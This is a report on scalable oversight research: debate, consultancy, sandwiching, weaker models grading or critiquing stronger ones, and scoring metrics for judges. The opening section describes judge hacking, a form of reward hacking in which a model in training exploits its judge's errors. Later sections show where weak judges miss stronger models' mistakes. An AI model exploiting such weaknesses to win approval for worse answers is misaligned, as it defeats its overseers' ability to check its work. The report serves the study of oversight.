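# Experiments pairing weaker judges or critics with stronger answer models

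## Why weaker judges are paired with stronger models, and how the experiments work

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising an AI system on tasks where the system may be more capable than whoever checks its work. It arises from how companies train large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. A model writes an answer, a judge scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when people supply the scores, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when another model does. Either way, the model learns to produce answers the judge approves of, which can include bad answers that the judge mistakes for good ones.

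*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model in training exploits systematic errors in its judge, so that its scores keep rising while its answers get worse. This is called judge hacking here. The problem is worse when the judge is weaker than the model, and that pairing may become common, since a company could easily use its previous model to judge the next one. A judge is needed for summaries of very long documents and for open-ended research because no program can check them, as one can check the final answer in much of mathematics.

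Researchers cannot score an experiment on questions whose answers nobody knows, so they simulate the problem on a small scale with questions that have known answers. They pair a stronger model with a judge who is weaker in some respect, hide the answer key from the judge, and then compare the judge's verdicts with the key.

### Sandwiching

The experimental setup comes from a 2021 proposal by the researcher Ajeya Cotra. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) worked it out in full. It is called "sandwiching" because the model's ability lies between that of non-experts and experts. The non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without any help from the experts, including anything the experts have written. When the non-experts believe they have succeeded, they stop and the experts grade the result. If it falls short,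 the researchers revise the method and the non-experts try again. In Cotra's illustration, people with no medical training try to get sound medical advice from a model trained on a great deal of both accurate and nonsensical writing about medicine. The eventual aim is a method that works on the first attempt, with no experts to catch the mistakes.

Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version in which an existing answer key replaced the experts, and participants could chat with the model but not retrain it. One task was MMLU, which has multiple-choice exam questions in specialised subjects. The other was QuALITY, which has reading-comprehension questions about stories of some 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes per QuALITY question, so that nobody could read the whole story. On MMLU, participants scored 57.2% alone and 75.4% with the model, while the model's best score alone was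 65.6%. On QuALITY, they scored 48.6% alone and 76.8% with the model, while the model's best score alone was 66.9%.

The trial was small, with 100 questions per condition and four participants per task. The researchers excluded a fifth participant from each group who had outscored the model unaided and so did not fit the design. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers would not. The model's help raised their confidence as well as their accuracy, but on the 84 MMLU questions where the group's combined answer had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

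### The debate proposal

A judge who chats with a model has to find its mistakes alone. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed giving that job to a second model of equal strength. Two models each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and training rewards each model for winning. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, the best strategy for both models is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues say the claim is empirical and has to be tested in each setting.

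Their example is a question about where to go on holiday. One model says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate follows one line of objection and reply until it reaches a point the judge can settle, so the judge doesn't need to hear every consideration for and against each place.

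Irving and colleagues formalize the idea with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require. Let H be a judge that can run only fast (polynomial-time) computations. If H answers a question q alone, it can solve the problems in the class P. If a model supplies an answer x and H only checks it, the condition is "there is an x such that H(q, x) accepts", which gives the larger class NP. If an opponent can then reply with any y, the condition becomes "there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) accepts". If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, debate with perfect play can solve the problems in PSPACE, which are those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

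Counting primes is an example of how this works. One debater states how many primes lie below some huge number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must also be false, and the opponent points to that half. The first debater then splits that half in two and gives a count for each part. After enough rounds, the dispute is about a single number, and the judge only has to add, subtract and test whether that number is prime.

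All this assumes perfect play and a judge who makes no mistakes on the last step. Irving and colleagues worried that people may reject a sound argument because it contradicts what they already believe, or fail to understand the point that decides a technical debate. They also had no models that were better than people at the tasks of interest, so they suggested giving the debaters information the judge lacks, as a substitute for greater reasoning ability. Their first test did this with images of handwritten digits, and many later experiments have used texts.

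### Roles, protocols and baselines

Papers use different names for each part of these experiments. In this report, the answer model is the stronger model, which produces the answer being judged. It is also called the proposer, generator or policy. The judge is the weaker model or person who decides whether an answer is right, or which of two answers is. A critic comments on an answer's flaws. The protocol is the set of rules for who speaks, in what order, and what the judge sees.

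In a debate, two models argue before the judge, usually for opposing answers. They may write each round simultaneously or in turn, which lets the second speaker reply to the first. The 2018 proposal let both debaters choose their answers, even the same one. Most experiments instead assign one debater the right answer and the other a wrong one, to see whether the honest side wins. A proposer-critic debate concerns a single proposed answer, and the critic's role depends on its instructions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) let the critic endorse the answer if it agrees, which makes it more of a checker than an opponent.

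In consultancy, one model argues to the judge without an opponent. In assigned consultancy, the experimenters tell the model which answer to defend, and that answer is wrong half the time. In open consultancy, the model chooses which answer to defend.

Two baselines involve no argument. In direct answering, the judge answers the question without help. In answer-only grading, the judge sees the question and the proposed answer and gives a verdict. These are different tasks, since a judge may be able to spot a bad solution to a problem it can't solve.

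Papers do not use these names consistently. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), "direct QA" (question answering) means that the judge chooses between two answers on its own, with or without the source article. Elasky and colleagues use the term for the rate at which any model solves the problems by itself, which they use to gauge difficulty. They call open consultancy "consultancy" and answer-only grading "openings-only consultancy". *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) uses "consultancy" for assigned consultancy. It has no separate direct-answering group; each judge gives an answer before the debate and again after it.

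The choice of baseline can decide whether a protocol looks useful. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that when the debaters can read a text and the judge cannot, a judge answering alone has less information than one who hears a debate. Assigned consultancy is also easy to beat, because half the time its judge hears only the argument for the wrong answer. Open consultancy avoids this problem by letting the model choose its side, but its results depend heavily on how often the model is right. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a judge who believes whatever the model argues. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the correct side more than 90% of the time, so this judge would have scored above 90% without checking anything.

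### How experimenters make the gap

The simplest way to make a judge weaker is to hide information from it, such as the article a question is about. This creates an information asymmetry, which can exist between two copies of the same model. A capability gap is a difference in skill between models that see the same material. Kenton and colleagues argued in 2024 that experiments also need capability gaps, because future systems will probably exceed people in reasoning and creativity as well as in what they have read.

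Most experimenters create a capability gap by choosing a smaller or older model as the judge. They can also let the answer model reason at length while the judge must reply at once, or give the answer model tools that the judge lacks. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues, for example, gave some of their debaters a calculator. The judge can also be a person without expertise in the subject. Carro and colleagues used both non-experts and weaker models as judges, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater.

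The gap in ability between the stronger and weaker models varies widely. Elasky and colleagues report how often each of their models solves the problems alone. In one pairing, the debater solves 67.7% of competitive programming problems and the judge solves 59.0%. In another, the debater solves 62.5% of the visual puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 and the judge solves 12.5%. Carro and colleagues rank their models using public leaderboards, which they describe as a limited measure. The gap can also change during an experiment. In the 2026 training study by Kenton and colleagues, the answer model starts slightly worse than its judge at solving the problems but soon overtakes it.

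The judge's job is to tell right answers from wrong ones, so a more direct comparison than problem-solving ability is how much better the critic is than the judge at that task. This difference is the critic-judge gap. A model can be much better than the judge at solving problems but no better at finding errors in a solution.

### How experimenters score a judge

When a judge accepts or rejects single answers, TP is the number of right answers accepted, FN the number of right answers rejected, TN the number of wrong answers rejected, and FP the number of wrong answers accepted. Accepting a wrong answer is a false endorsement, which in training rewards the model for its mistake.

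Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of right answers the judge accepts and the share of wrong answers the judge rejects. Youden's J is the sum of those two shares minus one, so it gives the same information on a different scale, where a judge who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones scores 0 and a perfect judge scores 1.

An F1 score combines how many of the right answers the judge accepts with how many of the accepted answers are right. Its formula is 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN). Replacing TP with TN gives the F1 score on wrong answers, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. The Matthews correlation measures how closely verdicts track the truth, from −1 to 1:

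(TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Suppose an answer model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and four invented judges grade them.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Macro-F1 | Matthews correlation | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 60 of 60 | 40 of 40 | 60% | 50% | 0.375 | 0 (by convention) | 0 |
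| Tosses a coin | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 50% | 50% | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |
| Even-handed | 45 of 60 | 10 of 40 | 75% | 75% | 0.744 | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| Cautious | 30 of 60 | 0 of 40 | 70% | 75% | 0.697 | 0.53 | 0.5 |

The judge who accepts everything has 60% accuracy only because 60% of the answers are right. Its F1 score is 0.75 on right answers and 0 on wrong ones, which average to a macro-F1 of 0.375. The coin-tosser knows just as little but gets a macro-F1 of 0.495. A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that random guessing can earn quite different F1 scores depending on how often the judge says yes. The even-handed and cautious judges tie on Youden's J, but macro-F1 ranks one higher and the Matthews correlation ranks the other higher. The cautious judge may well be preferable for training, since it never endorses a wrong answer.

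Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 because accuracy would favour a judge who defaults to one verdict, and because the share of right answers differs between their settings. Kenton and colleagues chose the Matthews correlation for their 2026 study because it uses all four counts (true and false positives, true and false negatives) and is less distorted than accuracy when the numbers of right and wrong answers are very unequal.

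Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, prefer balanced accuracy and Youden's J, which do not change with the share of right answers as long as the rates at which the judge accepts right and wrong answers stay the same. They also show that if one model is right 10 percentage points more often than another, a judge with a J of 0.5 will on average report a difference of 5 points. In their simulations of choosing among three judges, balanced accuracy identified the judge that best ranked the models in 75.2% of cases, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1 and 67.5% for accuracy. Plain accuracy is usually adequate when the judge picks between one right and one wrong answer and the experimenters vary the order of the answers.

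Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to scoring the judge at all, since what matters in training is whether a model is rewarded more for honesty than for lying. They take the natural logarithm of the probability the judge gives the true answer after a model has argued for it, and subtract the logarithm of the probability the judge gives the false answer after a model has argued for that. If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, the result is about 0.29. A result of zero would mean that lying is rewarded as much as honesty.

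### Two questions for every experiment

Testing whether the effect depends on the size of the capability gap requires an experiment that changes the models while holding the task and protocol fixed. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues did this by keeping one model as the debater and trying four judges, the strongest of which was as capable as the debater. Even with this design, a very weak judge may fail because it cannot follow an argument, rather than because of the gap between the two models.

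The benefit of debate may depend on the task and the baseline. When the judge can't read the story being debated, debate may help mainly by showing the judge quotations from it, and that benefit should disappear once the judge can read the story. Debate may also show a gain over assigned consultancy but none over a judge who reads the proposed answer and hears no argument.

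## Graders and answer models of different sizes, compared in a grid

Answer-only grading, in which the judge hears no argument, needs only two models, so researchers can repeat it for many pairs. They can arrange the results in a grid, with a row for each judge and a column for each answer model. Each row shows how well one judge grades answers from weaker and stronger models, and each column shows how well judges of different strength grade the same answers. The cells where the judge is weaker than the answer model matter most for scalable oversight.

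### Two early experiments

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained each of five OpenAI models of different ability both to summarise some aspect of a text and to criticise such summaries. For example, one summary of a text about a quiet king in the video game Minecraft placed the story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that it should have mentioned the game.

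Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but their summaries were also harder to criticise. On most tasks, the gain in critical skill outweighed the added difficulty, so larger models were better at criticising their own work. When a small model criticises a large model's summary, it is a worse critic and the flaws are harder to find.

Writing a helpful critique is a different skill from giving a correct verdict. Saunders and colleagues made the critic name a flaw even when the summary had none, and separately asked the model whether the summary was flawed. They found no clear trend of the gap between critiques and verdicts narrowing as models grew. Even large models may therefore detect flaws they don't put into words.

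A year later, *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2023) crossed critics and answer models from Google's PaLM-2 family, which came in five sizes. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (short programs) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The critic analysed an answer and then called it correct or incorrect.

On the main benchmark, critics of medium size or smaller did little better than guessing on all three tasks. The largest, PaLM-2-L, clearly beat chance on GSM8K and TruthfulQA but scored only 54% on HumanEval. Luo and colleagues had left the smaller models' answers out of this benchmark, so a small critic was mostly judging answers from models of its own size or larger. In the grid cells where a large critic judged a small model's answers, accuracy was generally good.

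Larger models were better at judging their own answers on GSM8K, but on TruthfulQA models of every size were close to guessing. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model can catch an arithmetic slip by checking it again, but that a model that has learned a misconception will also apply it when acting as critic.

The near-chance scores come partly from how Luo and colleagues chose the answers. They picked the wrong answers that the answer model gave most often, programs that passed most but not all of the tests, and questions that the answer model answered inconsistently. A small critic would probably do better on a random sample of answers, which would include more obvious mistakes.

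### Stronger answer models make less obvious mistakes

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, built a much larger grid, with 15 models as both answer models and judges. Fourteen were open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The questions covered mathematics (2,347), college-level knowledge (1,196) and reasoning (901). A strong model tends to fail only on hard problems, which could make its errors look harder to spot than they are. Zhou and colleagues therefore measured how often judges rejected wrong answers using only problems that every answer model had got wrong at least once.

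In mathematics, the judge Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. This judge has more than twice as many parameters as Qwen3-32B but is worse at mathematics. It solved about 40% of one set of hard problems, while Qwen3-32B solved about 60%. Even if the judge accepted every right answer from Qwen3-32B, its balanced accuracy on that model's answers would be below 59%. In all three subjects, nearly every judge rejected a smaller share of wrong answers when the answer model was stronger. Judges had much less trouble with right answers. Most accepted more than 70% of them, and they accepted almost all of them when the answer model was strong.

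One probability problem shows how this happens. It asks how likely it is that two numbers, each picked at random by a different person from the first six primes, have an even sum. The sum is even if both people pick 2 or both pick odd primes, so the probability is 26/36, or 13/18. Llama-3.1-8B listed these cases correctly, but then added the case where the sum is odd and concluded that the probability was 1. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, caught the contradiction and worked out the right answer. GPT-4o left out the case where both people pick 2, and reasoned consistently from there to 25/36. Qwen2.5-72B judged this solution correct, even though it had already solved the problem itself.

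Zhou and colleagues then had GPT-4.1-mini check 98,782 wrong answers for contradictions, basic errors in arithmetic or fact, and missing conclusions. Stronger answer models made fewer of these errors. This supports the researchers' explanation, although GPT-4.1-mini may overlook subtler errors of the same kinds.

A better judge helped least when the answer model was strong. When GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B filtered mathematics answers, their results became more similar as the answer model improved, because both let more of its errors through. With strong answer models, filtering with either judge raised the share of right answers by at most about 10 percentage points. On reasoning questions answered by the strongest model, both judges rejected fewer than half of the wrong answers, and Qwen2.5-7B rejected more than GPT-4o.

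In this grid, the strength of the answer model had a large effect on whether judges noticed errors, even when the judge was strong. The size of the capability gap alone does not explain this pattern. If it did, using a stronger judge should help about as much as using a weaker answer model. Letting the judge reason at length only partly changed the results. Two Qwen3 models in their "thinking" mode rejected more wrong answers on easy problems than on hard ones, but they also missed more errors when the answer model was stronger.

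### Hard questions lead judges to reject right answers

Zhou and colleagues measured each problem's difficulty by how often their 15 models solved it. On harder problems, judges rejected more right answers, but their success at rejecting wrong answers showed no consistent trend.

The judges' written reasoning suggests why. A judge often solves the problem itself and compares results, so its own mistake can lead it to reject a correct answer. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag containing one ball of each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The chance that the bags end up with the same contents is 1/3, because two of the six balls Bob can choose are the colour Alice moved. GPT-4o calculated 1/5 and rejected the right answer. On hard problems, 39% of GPT-4o's mistaken rejections contained an error of this kind.

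On hard three-way multiple-choice questions, some judges scored below chance because they graded each answer by whether it matched their own. A judge that picks the wrong option rejects every correct answer and accepts wrong answers that match its own.

Skill at solving problems predicts skill at judging answers only at some levels of difficulty. On problems of medium difficulty, the correlation between the two was above 0.9. On hard mathematics problems, the judges' balanced accuracy levelled off at about 65% even as they became better solvers. On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B both solved nearly everything but differed by about 10 points as judges.

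### Judges accept mistakes that resemble their own

A company that uses its previous model to judge its next one is pairing two models from the same family. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested how much this matters with 37 models and nine sets of questions. They measured a judge's usefulness by what they call verifier gain. Suppose the answer model keeps producing answers until the judge accepts one. With unlimited attempts, the chance that the accepted answer is right equals the judge's precision, the share of accepted answers that are right. Subtracting the answer model's own accuracy gives the gain:

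verifier gain = precision − answer model's accuracy

For example, if 60 of 100 answers are right and the judge accepts 45 of those and 10 wrong ones, precision is 45/55, or about 82%, a gain of about 22 points over the original 60%. In a test with 144 pairs of models and up to ten attempts per question, pairs with a higher calculated gain tended to improve more in practice.

Gains were largest when judge and answer model came from different families, smaller within a family, and smallest when a model judged itself. Judges that were better at solving problems were more likely to accept wrong answers from their own family, but slightly less likely to accept them from other families. The strongest models gained almost nothing from judging themselves, possibly because they already check their work as they write. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's answers and 73% of DeepSeek's,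 but in only 1–2% of those from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. In 2023, Luo and colleagues had also found small gains on GSM8K, where letting a model discard answers it judged wrong before taking a majority vote added 0.4 to 1.4 points.

Lu and colleagues compared the wording of solutions and found that judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled the judges' own, even when the models came from different families. This suggests that model family was partly a proxy for similarity. Their averages include judges both weaker and stronger than the answer model, so they don't show how large the effect is for weaker judges.

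Judges also brought larger gains on mathematics, Sudoku and logic puzzles than on questions of fact. Checking a completed Sudoku is much easier than filling one in, whereas checking a fact takes roughly the same knowledge as supplying it. This pattern fits the earlier contrast between GSM8K and TruthfulQA.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity by the answers models choose. Two accurate models will agree often simply because both are right, so their measure removes the agreement one would expect by chance:

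similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with those accuracies would agree if their answers were independent. Two models that each get half of a set of ten-option questions right would choose the same option about 28% of the time by chance. If they choose the same option 60% of the time, their similarity is about 0.45. The full measure also uses the probability each model gives to every option.

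Goel and colleagues had 9 judges grade 39 models on 8,707 questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models that resembled it, partly because those models were often more accurate. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and marks still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and similarity had a greater effect on the smaller judges. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

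Choosing a judge from another company may help less as models improve. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that the more accurate ones made more similar mistakes, even when the researchers compared only models from different developers. They caution that these are correlations. To show that similarity causes the favourable marks, researchers would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable, and nobody has a good way to do that.

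The models in all three 2025 grids are far less capable than those of late 2026, so the rejection rates themselves may not apply to current pairs of graders and answer models.

### How many expert labels a judge can save

Developers also use judges to estimate how accurate a new model is without paying experts to mark every answer. The share of answers the judge accepts is a biased estimate, because the judge accepts some wrong answers and rejects some right ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) is one proposal for building these error rates into the estimate. The simplest correction of this kind is:

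accuracy = (share of answers accepted − f) / (t − f)

Here t is the share of right answers the judge accepts, and f is the share of wrong answers it accepts. The value of f depends on the answer model. By Zhou and colleagues' figures, Qwen2.5-72B as judge accepts 32% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong answers in mathematics and 83% of Qwen3-32B's. If Qwen3-32B is right 90% of the time and the judge accepts 95% of its right answers, the judge will accept 93.8% of all its answers. A developer who uses the f measured on Llama-3.1-8B will then get an estimated accuracy of 98% from the formula, instead of the true 90%.

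The developer therefore needs expert labels for some of the new model's answers. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of correcting its verdicts can cut the number of expert labels needed by more than half.

Yes-or-no verdicts show where the limit comes from. Experts label n randomly chosen answers, and the judge grades those and very many others at no cost. If the judge accepts a larger share of the experts' sample than of all the answers, the sample probably contains too many right answers, so the developer lowers the accuracy estimate. If the answer model's true accuracy is p and the Matthews correlation between verdicts and truth is ρ, the best adjustment of this kind reduces the variance of the estimate from p(1 − p)/n to (1 − ρ²)p(1 − p)/n. The developer can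 then reach the original precision with (1 − ρ²)n labels.

Now suppose the judge's verdicts are right no more often than the model's answers. In the notation of true and false positives and negatives, TP + TN is at most TP + FN, so TN is at most FN. In other words, at least half of the answers the judge rejects are actually right. If verdicts and truth are positively correlated, the most informative judge that meets this condition accepts no wrong answers and rejects equal numbers of right and wrong ones. For that judge:

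ρ² = 1 − 1/(2p)

This can never exceed one half, and it reaches one half only when the answer model is always right.

The table shows how many expert labels a developer would need with each of three invented judges. It assumes that the model is right 80% of the time and that the developer would need 1,000 labels without a judge.

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected | Correct verdicts | Expert labels needed |
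|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible at 80% accuracy | 75% | 100% | 80% | 625 |
| Equally good on right and wrong answers | 80% | 80% | 80% | about 735 |
| More accurate than the answer model | 95% | 95% | 95% | about 270 |

The calculation assumes that the experts make no mistakes and that their sample is random. It also needs the positive correlation, because if a judge were always wrong, the developer could reverse its verdicts and they would all be right. The limit applies to estimating a model's average accuracy. A weak judge may still be useful for choosing among several answers to one question, which is what verifier gain measures.

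### Grading without an answer key

All these experiments relied on an answer key. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) instead used the preferences of ten safety researchers to test whether models can tell which of two proposals for AI safety research is better.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for 45 questions. Four researchers scored the proposals for each question from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Before discussion, two researchers' preferences matched only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. After discussion, they matched 68% of the time, counting only judgments made with strong reported confidence. Baig and colleagues then kept pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77%.

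The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences 60% of the time, and the weakest about 41%. Because there were so few pairs, each score has a margin of error of about 10 points. Every model except Fable 5 was statistically indistinguishable from guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which are among the strongest models at other tasks. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap with the researchers, partly because Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

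Most of these judges are newer than the model that wrote the proposals, so being weaker than the answer model probably doesn't explain their poor results. Some failures came from sensitivity to order, as swapping two proposals changed some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 points. Others came from giving too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, which the instructions told models not to do. Removing that question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question. With more reasoning, Fable 5 improved from 48% at its lowest effort setting to 60% at its highest.

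The researchers' preferences are also an uncertain standard. The researchers had 90 minutes for 15 proposals, or six minutes each, before an hour of discussion. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that either the researchers or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. A model could therefore disagree with the researchers and still be right about which project would succeed.

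One way to check a judgment is to carry out the work. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) describes a benchmark built from points in long tasks where an agent could go in either of two directions. The recorded outcome determines which was better. The paper also cites earlier research in which judgments of ideas often reversed after someone carried the ideas out. This method needs an outcome to record, which may not be available for much safety research because it concerns the risks of AI systems that do not yet exist.

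## Weaker critics advising stronger models

A critic that solves fewer problems than the answer model might still improve the model's answers, for example by pointing out an overlooked condition, because the model can ignore bad advice. This might be true even though the judges in the grading grids often missed strong models' errors.

### The critique-and-refine loop

Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this idea in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* with a three-step loop. The strong model answers a question. The weak model reads both and writes a critique, which may be as general as a suggestion to check a boundary case. The strong model then revises its answer after reading the critique.

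The experiments used two pairs of models. Phi-4-mini (3.8 billion parameters) criticised Phi-4 (14 billion) on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit. Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-8B on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students. The Qwen critic solved 40.0% of these problems at the first attempt, and the answer model solved 71.7%.

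The researchers ran the loop up to 16 times per question and counted a question as solved if any revised answer was right.

| Answer model and questions | 1 attempt, alone | 1 attempt, with critique | 16 attempts, alone | 16 attempts, with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4, GPQA Diamond | 50.5% | 52.0% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Phi-4, IFEval | 61.6% | 72.1% | 77.8% | 90.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, AIME | 71.7% | 75.0% | 86.7% | 90.0% |

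At one attempt, only the IFEval gain is large. Each AIME gain in the table is two problems, and the AIME scores with and without critiques were identical at two and four attempts.

More varied answers can also raise the scores at 16 attempts. On a question with four options, 16 random guesses include the right answer 99% of the time. A critique could therefore raise Phi-4's GPQA score just by making the model change its answer more often. In practice, somebody would still have to pick the right answer out of the 16.

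### Critique or second attempt?

Each pass through the loop uses two answers from the strong model, while the baseline uses one, so a fairer comparison sets eight passes against 16 answers without critiques. In that comparison, the loop scores higher on IFEval (88.1% to 77.8%) and GPQA (86.4% to 83.8%) but lower on AIME (85.0% to 86.7%). The loop leads on IFEval at every budget, but on GPQA four passes score 77.3%, below the 81.3% for eight answers without critiques.

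To test whether the content of a critique matters, Jin and colleagues gave Phi-4 the same Phi-4-mini critique with each of its initial answers to a question. The "best" critique was one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, if one existed, and the "worst" had turned a right answer into a wrong one. A third condition used a random critique. At 16 attempts on GPQA, Phi-4 scored 92.4% with the best critiques, 87.4% with random ones and 83.3% with the worst, which was slightly below its 83.8% with no critique.

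On IFEval, the answer model still scored 88.0% with the worst critiques, keeping 10 of the 13 points gained by the ordinary loop. Much of that gain may come from reading the instructions a second time. The comparison is imperfect because on many questions there may have been no harmful critique to choose, so the "worst" one was an ordinary one. The scores are also noisy. With one attempt, there is only one critique to choose from, so all three conditions should score about the same, but on IFEval they range from 68.3% to 73.8%.

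Jin and colleagues conclude that a good critique can help with a different initial answer from the one it was written for. The scores at 16 attempts are weak evidence for this, because one of the 16 initial answers is the one the critique had already fixed, and a single right answer is enough to solve the question. Accuracy on the other 15 answers would be a better test. Good critiques also can't explain why reusing the best critique scored higher than the ordinary loop (92.4% against 90.4%). If the ordinary loop failed on a question, none of its critiques had led to a right answer, so there was no "best" critique to reuse.

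Two controls are missing, one in which the strong model revises its answer without any critique and one in which it criticises its own answer.

An experiment in *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) suggests that most of the gain after a critique can come from the second attempt itself. The critic was Qwen2.5-7B, and the answer model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which is the same size but much better at reasoning. On TheoremQA, which covers mathematics, engineering, physics and finance, the answer model scored 21.6% alone and 29.8% after comments from a critic with ordinary fine-tuning. That critic judged only 24.4% of the answers correctly, about what it would have scored by approving everything, so it is unlikely to have found the errors that the answer model then fixed. With a critic that had much better judgment, the score was only slightly higher, at 30.4%.

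### Distilling critiques into the strong model

Jin and colleagues also trained the strong model so that it would keep the benefit without needing a critic. In each round, the model writes eight answers to every training question, receives a critique of each and revises. A critique survives if the revised answer is correct and the critique also meets a rubric for relevance and usefulness. The researchers then compare two versions of the same model as they process the original answer. The teacher sees the critique and the student does not. Training reduces the following sum over the tokens (words or parts of words) of the answer:

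loss = Σ KL( student's next-token probabilities ‖ teacher's next-token probabilities )

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. So the student learns to write as if it had already read the critique. The next round starts with new answers, which contain different mistakes.

Phi-4's average accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7% with critiques from a fine-tuned Phi-4-mini. A second experiment paired Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B-Base on GPQA questions outside the Diamond set, 129 for training and 121 for testing. Average accuracy rose from 38.2% to 42.7% in the sixth round but fell to 39.3% by the tenth. The researchers highlight the peaks, which overstates the gains because they selected each peak using the same questions they used to measure it.

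The filter also relies on an answer key, which overseers of really difficult work would not have. Jin and colleagues report no run that used the key without the critiques, such as one that trained the strong model on its own correct answers. *CriticSearch* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of giving the critic an answer key in a related method, in which a 7B critic rated each search a 7B model made during training. The trained model averaged 35.3% without a critic, 36.6% with a critic that could not see the correct answers, and 38.4% with one that could.

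### Critics trained by reinforcement learning

Another approach is to train the critic and leave the answer model unchanged. *RL4F* (2023) describes an early version that trained a critic to help GPT-3 repair its answers. The critic's reward depends on whether the revised answer is right, so it learns to give feedback that helps the answer model, unlike critics trained to win against one.

Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, applied this approach to programming. They first let Qwen2.5-Coder-32B write critiques with hints from test results, such as the input on which a program failed, and then fine-tuned it to write similar critiques without the hints. Next came reinforcement learning. For each program, the critic wrote eight critiques, the answer model revised the program once for each, and a critique earned a reward R of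 1 if the revision passed every test and 0 otherwise. The training signal for each critique was:

advantage = (R − average reward of the eight) / standard deviation of the eight rewards

If three of the eight revisions pass, for example, a successful critique gets about +1.29 and an unsuccessful one about −0.77. If all eight pass or all eight fail, the critic learns nothing from that program.

The critic advised another copy of Qwen2.5-Coder during training. Xie and colleagues then paired the critic with GPT-4o, which it had never advised. The table shows the share of problems solved after one revision.

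| Critic advising GPT-4o | CodeContests | LiveCodeBench | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 32.3% | 77.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, untrained | 20.2% | 35.4% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o itself | 21.0% | 34.8% | 77.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, trained | 23.0% | 33.4% | 77.8% |

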